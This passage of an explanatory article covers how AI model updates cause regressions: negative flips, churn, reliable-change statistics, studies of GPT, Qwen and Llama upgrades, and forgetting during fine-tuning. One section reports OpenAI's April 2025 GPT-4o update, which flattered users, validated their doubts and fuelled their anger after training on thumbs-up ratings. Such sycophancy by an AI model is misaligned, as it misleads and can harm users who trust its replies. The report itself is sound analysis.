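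Xu and Wu simulated an ordinary comparison by picking one answer per question at random from each version. Across all comparisons, this produced 175 apparent negative flips, of which only 87 were reliable regressions under the full procedure. Another 54 were inconclusive, 26 were practically unchanged and eight were reliable improvements. The single answers also missed 115 of the 202 reliable regressions.

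Repeating each question doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions, since another equally good set might favour the other version. Wang calls this data noise, and calls the variation in a model's answers prediction noise. He illustrates both with HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, and two models that solve about half of them. With one attempt per problem, the models' overall scores must differ by 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to eight points, and also averaging over repeated attempts lowers it to between two and four. A developer who cares only about a fixed list of cases can ignore data noise, but both kinds affect an NFR meant to predict behaviour on new cases.

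### The reliable change index

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) borrowed a method that clinical psychologists use to tell whether a patient's test score has changed by more than measurement error. He tested two pairs of small open models (Llama 3 and 3.1, and Qwen 2.5 and 3) on 2,000 multiple-choice questions about physics, law, psychology and economics. Each model answered every question ten times.

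The reliable change index (RCI) of a question is the change in its share of right answers divided by the typical error in such a change:

$$\text{RCI} = \frac{p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}}}{\sqrt{\text{SEM}_{\text{old}}^2 + \text{SEM}_{\text{new}}^2}}, \qquad \text{SEM} = \text{SD} \times \sqrt{1 - r}$$

SEM is a model's standard error of measurement, and SD is the standard deviation of its scores across the questions. To estimate the reliability $r$, Cacioli split each question's ten answers at random into two groups of five and checked how closely the two groups' scores agreed. A change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96. For both pairs, this required a change of at least two right answers out of ten.

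| | Llama 3 → 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 → 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% → 38.6% | 44.9% → 47.7% |
| Reliably better | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Reliably worse | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Total churn | 21.3% | 28.0% |

In both pairs, the small net gain in accuracy was the difference between much larger gains and losses. Llama 3.1 became less accurate in physics and Qwen 3 in law, while each improved in the other three subjects.

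The threshold of two answers out of ten is too low for some questions. If two identical versions of a model were each right half the time on a question, they would differ by at least that much in about 50% of comparisons. The threshold is low because the RCI uses the same error for every question, and Cacioli's test contained many questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, which lowered that error. So some of the churn must be noise, but most of the changes were much larger than the threshold. The identical versions would differ by at least four answers out of ten in only about 12% of comparisons. If we count only changes of that size, churn is still about 15% for Llama and 24% for Qwen.

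Cacioli's permutation test is less informative than Xu and Wu's. For Qwen, it gave 299 as the most regressions one would expect by chance, and the actual number was 254. This seems to suggest that the regressions were noise. However, 299 is also roughly the upper limit one would get by tossing a coin to decide the direction of each of Qwen's 560 reliable changes. The test probably swapped all ten answers to a question between versions at once, which reverses a change but doesn't make it smaller. It would then show whether gains outnumber losses, not whether the changes are real. (The Llama counts in this test contradict those in the rest of the paper.)

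For the Llama pair, Cacioli also compared single answers at temperature zero. Of the 329 answers that changed between right and wrong, 83 (25%) were not reliable changes by the RCI. The comparison also missed 179 (42%) of the 425 reliable changes. Those 83 are about 5% of the unchanged questions, not 25% as the abstract says. Not all of these disagreements are errors in the single-answer comparison, because the RCI classifications are also noisy and come from answers at a higher temperature.

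### Changes that right and wrong don't capture

A model can also change from one wrong answer to another, which leaves accuracy, NFR and churn unchanged. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) argue that this matters because users may have learned to work around the old version's mistakes. They propose counting every case in which the new answer is wrong and different from the old one, which also includes negative flips.

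Changes from one wrong answer to another may be common. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) points out that if a wrong answer to a question with four options changes at random, it has only a one in three chance of becoming right. Random changes would therefore produce about two new wrong answers for every right one.

If an answer has several parts, the result depends on whether testers count flips in the parts or in the whole. When Cai and colleagues retrained their parser with a new seed, the NFR was 3.67% for whole sentences and 1.55% for single words. But negative flip impact, the share of errors that are new, was lower for sentences (10%) than for words (19%).

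A text has no single correct summary, so Echterhoff and colleagues score each summary by how similar it is to one written by a person. A negative flip is any case where the new model's summary scores lower than the old model's. In their example, they use ROUGE-1, which measures how many words two texts share. When they replaced Llama 1 with Llama 2, the average score for summaries of conversations rose from 32.06 to 32.28, but 49% of the summaries scored lower than before.

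That 49% is much less alarming than it would be if answers were marked right or wrong, because even a tiny drop in score counts. Two equally good models that word their summaries differently would each score lower than the other on about half of them. Echterhoff and colleagues therefore also report the average sizes of the gains and losses. If half the summaries gain six points and the other half lose five, the average rises by only half a point, but many users will see a clearly different result. A lower ROUGE-1 score can also mean only that the new summary uses different words for the same content.

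Testers can have another language model judge the answers instead, but that model may change too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) tested whether new versions of such judges grade differently from old ones. The differences for the Qwen and Mistral judges remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple comparisons. The Gemma judge seemed to become stricter, with a p-value of 0.045, but that difference was not significant after the correction. A developer who updates the judge and the tested model at the same time can't tell which caused a change in the scores.

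## How much do real model updates break?

Xu and Wu used a procedure that separates real changes from chance to count what customers gain and lose when they move from one OpenAI model to the next. In July and August 2026, they tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 questions from three public tests, asking each model every question 50 times. SuperGPQA (500 questions) covers graduate-level knowledge, Omni-MATH (100 hard problems) covers olympiad mathematics, and IFBench (300 prompts) checks whether a reply follows exact instructions.

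The last two columns of the table count only reliable changes, which must amount to at least 20 percentage points.

| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 → 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 → 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
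| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 → 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

All nine comparisons contain both gains and losses. In the six where the average score rose, between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions still became reliably worse. The largest average gain, 7.3 points in mathematics, came with the loss of six problems out of 100. Where the average fell, between 6.7% and 10.7% of the questions became reliably better.

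The second upgrade undid some of the changes from the first. In mathematics, results changed on 23 problems from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and on 24 from GPT-5.5 to Sol, but on only 15 from GPT-5.4 directly to Sol. A customer who skipped GPT-5.5 would therefore have seen fewer unexpected changes than one who installed both upgrades.

The counts depend somewhat on the 20-point threshold. Raising it to 25 points reduces the number of mathematics problems on which GPT-5.5 did reliably worse from six to three. For the knowledge questions, the figure falls only from 5.0% to 4.6%.

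An average can also hide a loss in one subject. The overall knowledge score rose with both upgrades, but the score on the 57 medical questions fell from 71.3% to 68.1% with GPT-5.5 before rising to 74.4% with Sol. Fifty-seven questions are weak evidence about medicine in general, but a hospital that cared about exactly these questions would have been better off waiting for Sol.

### Wrong answers or wrong format?

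The loss on IFBench is less simple than it appears in the table. The test's official program can score each reply in two ways. Strict scoring, which the table uses, checks the reply exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring cleans up surface formatting first, then runs the same checks.

| | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict score | 62.8% | 64.6% | 60.7% |
| Loose score | 69.1% | 69.7% | 69.7% |

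From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by only 0.04. Out of 15,000 replies from each model, those that failed because of their format rose from 771 to 1,352, while wrong replies rose only from 4,528 to 4,534.

Whether this is a regression depends on whether a person or a program reads the reply. A person may not notice a stray formatting mark, but a program that expects an exact format can fail because of one. Xu and Wu therefore recommend reporting both strict and loose scores. But they give the shares of reliably better and worse prompts only for strict scoring, so the flat average under loose scoring could hide gains and losses that cancel out.

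An upgrade can also change what a reply costs, since companies usually charge per token. On the mathematics problems, GPT-5.5 used about half as many tokens as GPT-5.4 and scored higher. On IFBench, Sol used more tokens than GPT-5.5. The median per request rose only from 992 to 1,118, but the 95th percentile, which only one request in 20 exceeds, rose from 3,339 to 5,613. Average usage can hide such increases, just as an average score can hide new errors. Xu and Wu cite a public statement by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux that the team had looked at average and median usage before Sol's launch and missed cases where usage was much higher.

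### What the shares can't predict

Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models' scores could still change, since questions that every model always gets right, or always gets wrong, can't be used to tell models apart. They tried 11 tests with 30 questions each and counted the questions that at least one model got right between 10% and 90% of the time. To be chosen, a test needed at least 35% of its questions to meet this condition. Omni-MATH had 21 out of 30, while MMLU-Pro, a widely used knowledge test, had only two.

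The share of questions whose results change would therefore probably be much lower on a test like MMLU-Pro, or for a company whose customers mostly ask things that every recent model can answer. But public test questions differ from what users ask, and the share could be higher than the study found for a company whose software depends on exact formats or on long tasks with many steps. The study used only single requests and three models from one company.

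The overall share of reliably changed questions, between 12% and 24%, is close to the 21% to 28% that Cacioli found in small open models. His standard for a reliable change was looser, so the ranges aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that such churn isn't limited to small models.

### Replacing a model that grades search results

Companies and researchers also use language models to grade other systems' output. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had models grade how well a passage of text answers a search query, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3. They kept the instructions fixed, swapped in successive model versions from six product lines and compared the grades with those of human assessors. A grade counted as correct only if it matched the human grade exactly.

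The table shows some results with UMBRELA, a prompt that asks for a grade directly. The queries come from two sets, published in 2019 and 2020.

| Change of model | Accuracy, 2019 set | Accuracy, 2020 set | Correct grades lost, as a share of all grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 → Llama 3.1 | 23.0% → 35.9% | 23.8% → 40.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 → Llama 3 | 35.9% → 23.0% | 40.7% → 23.8% | 21.8% |
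| GPT-4o Mini → GPT-5 Mini | 55.8% → 35.6% | 60.3% → 38.7% | 28.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 → Qwen 3 | 58.1% → 42.8% | 59.5% → 48.8% | 22.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash → 3.8 Flash | 45.0% → 46.7% | 51.6% → 51.2% | 2.3% |

Yu and colleagues describe the losses as shares of the older model's correct grades, but the numbers are only consistent with shares of all grades. GPT-4o Mini's accuracy was about 21 points higher than GPT-5 Mini's, so at least 21% of all grades must have gone from right to wrong. If the reported 28% loss were a share of GPT-4o Mini's correct grades, it would be only about 16% of all grades. The updates therefore lost nearly half of GPT-4o Mini's correct grades and more than a quarter of Llama 3's.

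The two Llama rows compare the same grades in opposite directions. Every correct grade that a customer loses by going back to Llama 3 is one that the upgrade had gained, so the 21.8% is the upgrade's positive flip rate. This rate is higher than the upgrade's NFR whenever accuracy rises. Yu and colleagues mention the reverse change because providers often cut the price of an older model when a new one appears, which gives customers a reason to switch back.

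Llama 3 is also a weak example of lost ability. Its accuracy was slightly below the 25% expected from picking one of the four grades at random. Its grades were somewhat correlated with the human ones (about 0.4), but some of the correct grades that disappeared with Llama 3.1 were probably lucky.

GPT-5 Mini's accuracy fell much more than its correlation with the human grades, which fell from 0.61 to 0.56 on the 2019 set and from 0.550 to 0.544 on the 2020 set. A model that marks every passage one grade lower than before keeps the same correlation but loses its exact matches. GPT-5 Mini may therefore have shifted its cutoffs between grades without becoming much worse at telling good passages from bad ones.

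The losses also depended on the prompt. A second method, EXAM, has the model check a passage against a list of questions, then converts the results into a grade. With EXAM, the same move from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini lost only 11.5%, and accuracy rose on both sets. But smaller updates usually lost more with EXAM than with the direct prompt. The move from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, for example, lost 11.5% with EXAM and 4.8% with the direct prompt. A company therefore can't tell how an update will affect one prompt by testing it with another.

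Yu and colleagues set the temperature to zero and repeated the 2019 test three times for the Gemini Flash models. Average accuracy barely varied between runs, but individual grades could still have changed in both directions and cancelled out. A small loss like the 2.3% may therefore be partly due to chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain a loss of 28%.

To find out why correct grades disappeared, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the written reasoning of older and newer Gemini Flash versions in more than 11,000 cases. With the direct prompt, the most common fault (31%) was that the newer model gave too much weight to one keyword or side topic. With EXAM, a third of the losses came from marking slightly relevant passages as irrelevant, and in another 18%, the final grade contradicted the model's own reasoning. The researchers checked 50 of these diagnoses by hand and agreed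 with them. But some of the errors Gemini 3.8 Flash diagnosed were its own, and a model's written reasoning doesn't necessarily show what produced its grade.

### The dispute over ChatGPT in 2023

Early updates to ChatGPT raised the question of whether they had damaged the model's ability or only changed its habits. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Many users already suspected that GPT-4 had got worse, and the results seemed to prove them right.

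| Task for GPT-4 | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Code that runs exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code without the text around it | 52% | 70% |
| Questions answered with a Wikipedia search tool | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |

The two rows about code come from the same replies to 50 easy programming problems. The prompt asked for code only, but the June version added quotation marks to format it for display, which stopped the code from running. Once the researchers removed them, the June version solved more problems than the March version. The search tool also needed replies in a particular format, but there it was the March version that failed to produce them, even when it had found the right answer.

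Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study had measured behaviour, not capability. A model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, which developers rarely repeat because it is expensive. Later training is cheaper and more frequent, and can bring out or suppress an ability. So a model may still be able to do something it no longer does in response to a given prompt.

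They also criticised the number test, which at that time contained only 500 primes. When they added 500 composite numbers (numbers that aren't prime), they found that the March version called nearly everything prime and the June version called nearly everything composite. By their account, neither version could tell primes from composites, and the March version had scored well only because its usual answer was correct for every number in the original test.

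Chen and colleagues added 500 composites in a revised version of the paper, which gives the figures in the table. The March version still got 84% right, which it could not have done by always answering "prime". Narayanan and Kapoor had chosen harder composites. They used only products of two primes and left out numbers with a factor below 30, so that the model couldn't rely on easy clues such as the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have a factor below 30. The March version could evidently identify many easy composites while guessing on the hard ones.

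Even so, the June result doesn't prove that GPT-4 had lost the ability. The prompt included a request to think step by step. GPT-4's replies averaged 638 characters in March but only four in June, because the June version just answered yes or no. Without that request, the March version got only 60% right, compared with 51% for the June version. Most of the drop therefore came from the June version no longer thinking step by step when asked.

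The difference may not matter much to users. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that software built on the model can break either way, and that knowing a new prompt might restore the old ability is little comfort. The difference matters more for the repair, because a developer can strip the extra marks or reword the prompt if only the format has changed, but may need another model if the ability is lost.

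Some changes went beyond format. On the medical exam, 12.2% of GPT-4's answers were different in June, although its score fell by only about four points. Chen and colleagues didn't measure how many exam answers would have changed without an update, but they did measure this for GPT-3.5 on an opinion survey. There, 27% of the answers changed between March and June, compared with 2.8% when they ran the March version twice and 7.0% when they ran the June version twice.

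In 2023, customers could at least choose between dated versions, but some model names don't refer to a fixed version, and the provider can replace the model behind them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which Kirgis and colleagues queried ChatGPT-5 twice under one such name, two months apart. Between the two tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed.

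### An update that passed its tests

All these studies looked for changes that researchers knew how to score. But the main fault in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, was something that the company's release tests didn't measure. The model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

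OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had meant the update to improve the model's default personality and make it feel more intuitive. It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

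Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users compared the new model with the old one and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of the release tests tracked. OpenAI released the model despite these impressions because the test results and user feedback were favourable.

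The user trial was unlikely to expose the problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal that the update had just begun to reward. If people tend to approve of replies that agree with them, a model that has learned to agree too much will do well in such a trial, however many users it includes.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

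OpenAI published no figures on how much more sycophantic the model had become, so nobody can compare the size of this regression with those in the other studies. The account of the mistake is also OpenAI's own, and the company calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment.

### A decline without a new model

A year later, Anthropic explained a similar failure in Claude Code, its programming assistant. Users had complained for six weeks that its work was getting worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the language models hadn't changed, but Anthropic had made three changes to the software around them in March and April 2026.

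The first lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers. The second was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, to speed up sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. According to Anthropic's account, which Willison (2026) quotes, a bug repeated the deletion at every later step, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

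The third change, on 16 April, was an instruction to keep final replies within 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between tool uses within 25 words. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that tests with a wider set of tasks later showed a 3% drop in quality, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic says it had trouble at first distinguishing them from the normal variation in user feedback, and that neither its own use of the product nor its tests reproduced the problems. Its tests missed a loss of quality in programming, which is what the product is for, whereas OpenAI's had missed a behaviour that nobody had written a test for.

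The case also shows how little a comparison of two models can cover. Anyone who repeated Xu and Wu's procedure in those weeks by sending questions directly to Anthropic's models would have found nothing, because only Claude Code had changed.

### Why a more accurate model can make a team worse

A regression does more damage when it affects answers that people have learned to rely on. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will soon return to hospital. The AI is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can trust it with elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with one that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and keeps trusting its predictions for them.

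Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with a game for paid online workers. In each of 150 rounds, a player saw an object, such as a blue square, and an AI called Marvin recommended labelling it defective or not defective. The player could accept the recommendation or have the correct answer computed. Accepting earned 4 cents if the recommendation was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, while having the answer computed earned nothing.

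Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a player who always accepted would earn 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents on average. Players could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong. Marvin's errors followed a pattern, such as being wrong about every blue square.

After 75 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For one group, the update was compatible, meaning that it introduced no new errors. For example, Marvin might have failed on all blue squares before the update and only on small blue squares after it. For a second group, the update was incompatible, meaning that Marvin also failed on objects it used to get right. For a third group, the update left the pattern of errors unchanged.

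Players with the compatible update did better than they would have with the old Marvin. Players with the incompatible update did worse, even though their new Marvin was more accurate, because they had to learn a new pattern of errors. Their results stabilized again as they learned it.

The payments show how large the effect can be. Suppose a player knows the old pattern perfectly. She accepts the 80% of recommendations that are right and has the rest computed, which earns 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per round. In the worst case, all of the new Marvin's errors, 15% of the total, fall on objects that she has learned to trust. If she keeps to her old rule, she still accepts 80% of the recommendations, but now 65% of the total are right and 15% are wrong:

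$$0.65 \times 4 - 0.15 \times 16 = 0.2 \text{ cents}$$

Her earnings almost disappear, even though Marvin makes a quarter fewer errors. With a compatible update, she would still earn 3.2 cents by following the same rule, and she could earn 3.4 by learning which extra recommendations to accept.

The game is deliberately artificial. Players can't become experts at the task, and they find out after every round whether they were right. A doctor may learn only weeks later that a prediction was wrong, or never, so she would probably need much longer to notice a new pattern of errors. But she may know enough to spot some of the errors herself, which the players couldn't.

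To measure how well an update preserves what users have learned, Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version gets right}}$$

This is one minus the conditional NFR, so a score of 1 means no negative flips. For the search graders, it would be about 0.71 for the move from Llama 3 to 3.1 and about 0.52 for the move from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini.

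The score counts every case that the old version got right, because a developer with many users can't track when each of them has learned to trust the AI. Ideally, it would count only the cases in which a particular user trusts the AI, since a new error does little harm if the user would have checked the answer anyway.

Bansal and colleagues also trained classifiers on real data to predict whether offenders would reoffend, whether borrowers would default and whether hospital patients would die. For each task, they trained one classifier on 200 cases and then a replacement on 5,000. The replacements ranked cases by risk more accurately, but their compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76.

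The lowest score, 0.40 for a logistic regression that predicted deaths, is hard to believe if it follows the formula. It would mean that the new classifier failed on 60% of the patients the old one got right. If the old one was right about 70% of patients, the new one would be wrong about at least 42% of all patients, even though AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77. Bansal and colleagues also write that the score is zero if all the errors are new, which fits a different measure, the share of the new classifier's errors that the old one also made. If 0.40 is that share, 60% of the new classifier's errors were ones the old one didn't make, which is far more plausible.

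Showing the AI's confidence could help users notice where a new version is weak, but Bansal and colleagues caution that confidence scores are often poorly calibrated.

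## Why does training on one mistake change other answers?

A neural network uses the same parameters for every case instead of storing a separate entry for each, so changing the parameters to correct one answer can also change others. A short derivation gives the approximate size of this side effect.

Let $f(x)$ be the network's score for a case $x$. Suppose a developer trains the network on case A, which it gets wrong. The gradient $\nabla f(A)$ is a list with one number per parameter, which gives how much the score for A rises when that parameter rises slightly. A training step changes the parameters by

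$$\Delta\theta = \eta \, e \, \nabla f(A)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The error signal $e$ is positive if the score for A should go up and negative if it should go down. For another case B, a small change in the parameters changes the score by about $\nabla f(B) \cdot \Delta\theta$, so

$$\text{change in } f(B) \approx \eta \, e \, \nabla f(A) \cdot \nabla f(B)$$

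The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products. If the inner product is positive, the scores for A and B move in the same direction. That helps when both scores should go up, but if B's should stay low, correcting A raises B's score too and makes an error on B more likely. If the inner product is zero, B's score hardly changes.

This is easy to check in a model with two inputs and two weights. The model multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results to get a score, and answers "yes" if the score is positive. The gradient for a case is the case's two inputs, and the formula is exact. The model starts with weights of 0.5 and −1 and gets case A wrong. The developer corrects this by adding 0.6 times A's inputs to the weights.

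| Case | Should score | Weights (0.5, −1) | After the correction (1.1, −0.4) | Weights (2, −1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 1) | positive | −0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| B = (0.5, 1) | negative | −0.75 | 0.15 | −0.5 |
| C = (1, −1) | positive | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The inner product of A with itself is 2, so A's score rises by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The inner product of A and B is 1.5, so B's score rises by 0.9 and B becomes a negative flip. The inner product of A and C is zero, so C's score doesn't change.

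The last column shows that the model can get all three cases right. B went wrong because the developer trained on A alone, and nothing in that training kept B's score negative. Adding only 0.3 times A would have fixed A without breaking B, bringing A's score to 0.1 and leaving B's at −0.3. But the usual loss keeps falling as A's score rises, even after the answer is right, so further training on A alone would eventually push B's score above zero.

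Some conflicts have no such solution. Suppose a fourth case, (2, 2), should score negative. Its score is always twice A's, so no choice of weights can make both scores correct. The classifier with three cues described earlier had the same problem. About 60 of its errors looked exactly like 2,100 cases it got right, so changing its answer for the 60 would have made the other 2,100 wrong. More training can't help in these cases, and the developer has to give the model more information or use a different kind of model.

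### Flips from retraining alone

The weights (2, −1.5) and (0.9, −0.8) both get A, B and C right. But for a new case, (1, 1.2), the first pair gives a score of 0.2 and the second gives −0.06. Two models can therefore agree on every training case and still disagree on a new one, especially if its score is close to zero.

A large network has a vast number of possible settings that fit its training data about equally well, and the one it ends up with depends partly on the random seed. This explains the negative flips described earlier between two copies of the same ImageNet classifier, and between parsers that differed only in their seed.

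A developer who retrains a model from scratch to remove one error will get these flips as well. To find out how many flips the correction itself caused, the developer can retrain the old version on its old data with a new seed and count the flips for comparison.

### Correcting one answer in a language model

In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren (2024) corrected language models one error at a time and recorded which earlier answers changed. In one example, the model FLAN-T5 had to pick the option that is not a type of research used for evaluation. It chose "media release", and they trained it to choose "behavior study", the answer marked correct in the test. The model's first answer looks better, since a media release isn't research, but the side effect doesn't depend on which answer was right. After this training, the model changed its answer to an unrelated question. It had correctly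 labeled two questions about losing weight quickly "duplicates", but now it labeled them "not duplicates".

On the research question, training lowered the logits of the words "not" and "duplicates" by 3.38 and 3.78. This didn't change the answer there, because neither word had any real chance of being chosen. About a tenth of the change carried over to the question about losing weight, where these two words were the leading candidates.

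| First word of the answer | Logit before | Logit after |
|---|---|---|
| "Duplicates" | −2.23 | −2.63 |
| "Not" | −2.30 | −2.56 |

"Duplicates" had been ahead by only 0.07, so a small difference between the two changes was enough to reverse the order. No one could have predicted from the two questions alone that training on one would change the answer to the other.

Jin and Ren repeated this for many errors and three models, and checked each corrected model on examples from 36 tasks it had learned earlier. The answers to between 1% and 10% of these examples went from right to wrong, depending on the model and the training method. The average score on old examples fell by 8% per correction for BART0, the smallest model. It fell by less than 0.15% for the FLAN-T5 models, presumably because gains on other old examples cancelled most of the losses.

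The damage builds up when developers make many corrections in a row. After a sequence of corrections, the FLAN-T5 models had lost between 3.3% and 5.5% of their score on old examples. Later corrections also undid earlier ones. More than 95% of the corrections worked immediately after training, but in one set-up only 67% still worked at the end of the sequence.

A correction can also fail to spread as far as it should. In the linear example, training on A had no effect on C, so if C had needed the same correction, the developer would have had to train on it separately. The same can happen with facts. When a language model learns to answer who a country's new president is, it should also change its answer to who lives in the presidential palace, but it will do so only if its answers to the two questions depend on the parameters in similar ways.

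Some editing methods try to make a correction more precise. Jin and Ren tested one, published by Mitchell and colleagues in 2021, in which a separate network adjusts the gradient before the update. It reduced the damage to old answers but also corrected fewer of the target errors.

### Which old answers does a model lose?

Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities during further training catastrophic forgetting, even when it is mild. If the derivation above were complete, inner products of gradients would predict which answers a model forgets. In *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren (2024) tested this on OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. They trained separate copies of the model on different tasks and measured how much worse each copy became at predicting the text of documents from its original training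 data.

The inner product of the gradients for a task and a document had a correlation of only 0.06 with the measured forgetting. Multiplying each document's gradient by the actual change in the parameters, which applies the formula to the whole training run at once, gave a correlation of practically zero (−0.003). Similarity between the texts of the task and the document didn't help predict forgetting either. The formula is accurate for one small step, but training takes many steps, and the gradients change along the way. The formula therefore explains how training on one case can affect another, but it is a poor way to predict the effects of a full training run.

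Forgetting still followed a fairly simple pattern. For the larger OLMo-7B, Jin and Ren made a table of how much the model forgot each of 141,876 documents after learning each of 85 tasks. They gave every task one number for how much it disrupts the model and every document one number for how easily the model forgets it. Multiplying the two numbers accounted for more than half of the variation in the table. Adding two more products of this kind, which can capture links between particular tasks and documents, raised the share to about 70%. For example, the model forgot pages from the programming site Stack Overflow less when it learned to summarise and more when it learned certain paraphrasing tasks.

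In a comparison on 19 tasks, three products explained over 88% of the variation in forgetting for the older Pythia and MPT models but only about 65% for the newer OLMo2. Forgetting may therefore be harder to predict in more capable models, although the largest model compared had only 13 billion parameters.

Because of this pattern, researchers can forecast which answers a model has lost without testing every old example. The researchers trained a version of OLMo-7B on a new task, checked 30 old examples and forecast which other answers had changed from right to wrong. They scored the forecasts by F1, which is high only if a forecast includes most of the lost answers and few false alarms. A perfect forecast scores 100, and random guessing scored 6.4.

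| Forecast | Familiar kinds of task | New kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Products of task and example numbers | 58.2 | 42.9 |
| Sum of one task number and one example number | 55.8 | 43.6 |
| Similarity between texts, learned by a network | 55.5 | 43.0 |

The sum did almost as well as the more flexible method, although it can't represent any link between a particular task and a particular example. Much of the predictable change in answers therefore comes from some tasks being disruptive and some answers being fragile. Developers can use this to decide which old examples to mix into the new training data.

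### Does a change in outputs predict forgetting?

Another way to forecast forgetting is to measure how much training has changed a model's outputs. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) started by observing that two training methods can teach a model the same task but cause very different amounts of forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce answers from another source, while reinforcement learning rewards right answers that the model produces itself. They trained dozens of copies of a small Qwen model on mathematics, science or the use of software tools. The copies trained with reinforcement learning scored almost the same as before on unrelated tests, while those that reached similar results on the new task through supervised fine-tuning lost some of their old abilities.

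The explanation they propose uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

$$\text{KL}(p_{\text{old}} \,\|\, p_{\text{new}}) = \sum_y p_{\text{old}}(y) \ln \frac{p_{\text{old}}(y)}{p_{\text{new}}(y)}$$

The sum runs over all possible answers $y$. It is zero if the new model gives every answer the same probability as the old one, and large if the new model gives almost no probability to answers that were likely under the old one.

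They studied this in detail with a small network that had learned to classify handwritten digits and items of clothing. Any even number counted as a right answer for an even digit, and any odd number for an odd digit. They then trained the network further on the digits alone. The table compares two ways the network could become 99% accurate when shown a 4.

| | "4" | "8" | "9" | KL divergence from the old network |
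|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old network | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| New network X | 74% | 25% | 1% | 0.43 |
| New network Y | 1% | 98% | 1% | 2.74 |

Both X and Y have stopped giving the wrong answer, but Y has also stopped giving the right answer it used to give most often. Across many training runs, the KL divergence on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The size of the change in the parameters accounted for only 34% to 58%, depending on how Shenfeld and colleagues measured it. The linear example suggests why parameter changes are a poor guide to forgetting, since a large change in the weights left case C unchanged. For the language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the lower figure to imprecise measurements.

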